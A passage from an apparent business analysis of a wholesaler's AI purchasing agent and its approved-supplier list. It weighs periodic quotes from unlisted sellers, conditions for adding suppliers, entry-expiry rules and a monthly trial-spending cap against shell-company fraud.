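The wholesaler could check the model against real prices by having its agent request quotes twice a year from three unlisted sellers of each major product. If a quote is 3% below the best approved price on $125,000 of cartons a year, switching could save $3,750 a year, well above the cost of admitting the seller. A low quote is weak evidence on its own, since a fraudulent seller can offer any price, but is a good reason to begin a KYB check.

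Three conditions should hold before the wholesaler widens the list for a product:

1. Staff can specify the product exactly and check it on arrival. Plain cartons qualify, but warehouse repairs or custom software do not, because there the cheapest bidder is more likely to disappoint.
2. The agent compares all the quotes. An agent that takes the first offer, as many did in *Magentic Marketplace*, gains nothing from a longer list.
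3. The suppliers actually bid. Nine names on a list are worth no more than three if six of them never send a quote.

Under the current policy, an entry expires after six months without an order, which would remove suppliers whose losing bids keep prices down. An entry should expire only after six months with neither an order nor a competitive quote.

The $10,000 monthly cap on all trial suppliers also limits how fast the list can grow. Each supplier's three trial orders, worth up to $2,900 in total, take about three months, so the cap allows about ten suppliers at a time, or 40 a year. Admitting all 192 would take nearly five years. Raising the cap would speed this up, but it would also increase what a group of shell companies could take in a month. The wholesaler would do better to keep the cap and first admit suppliers of the products it spends the most on.
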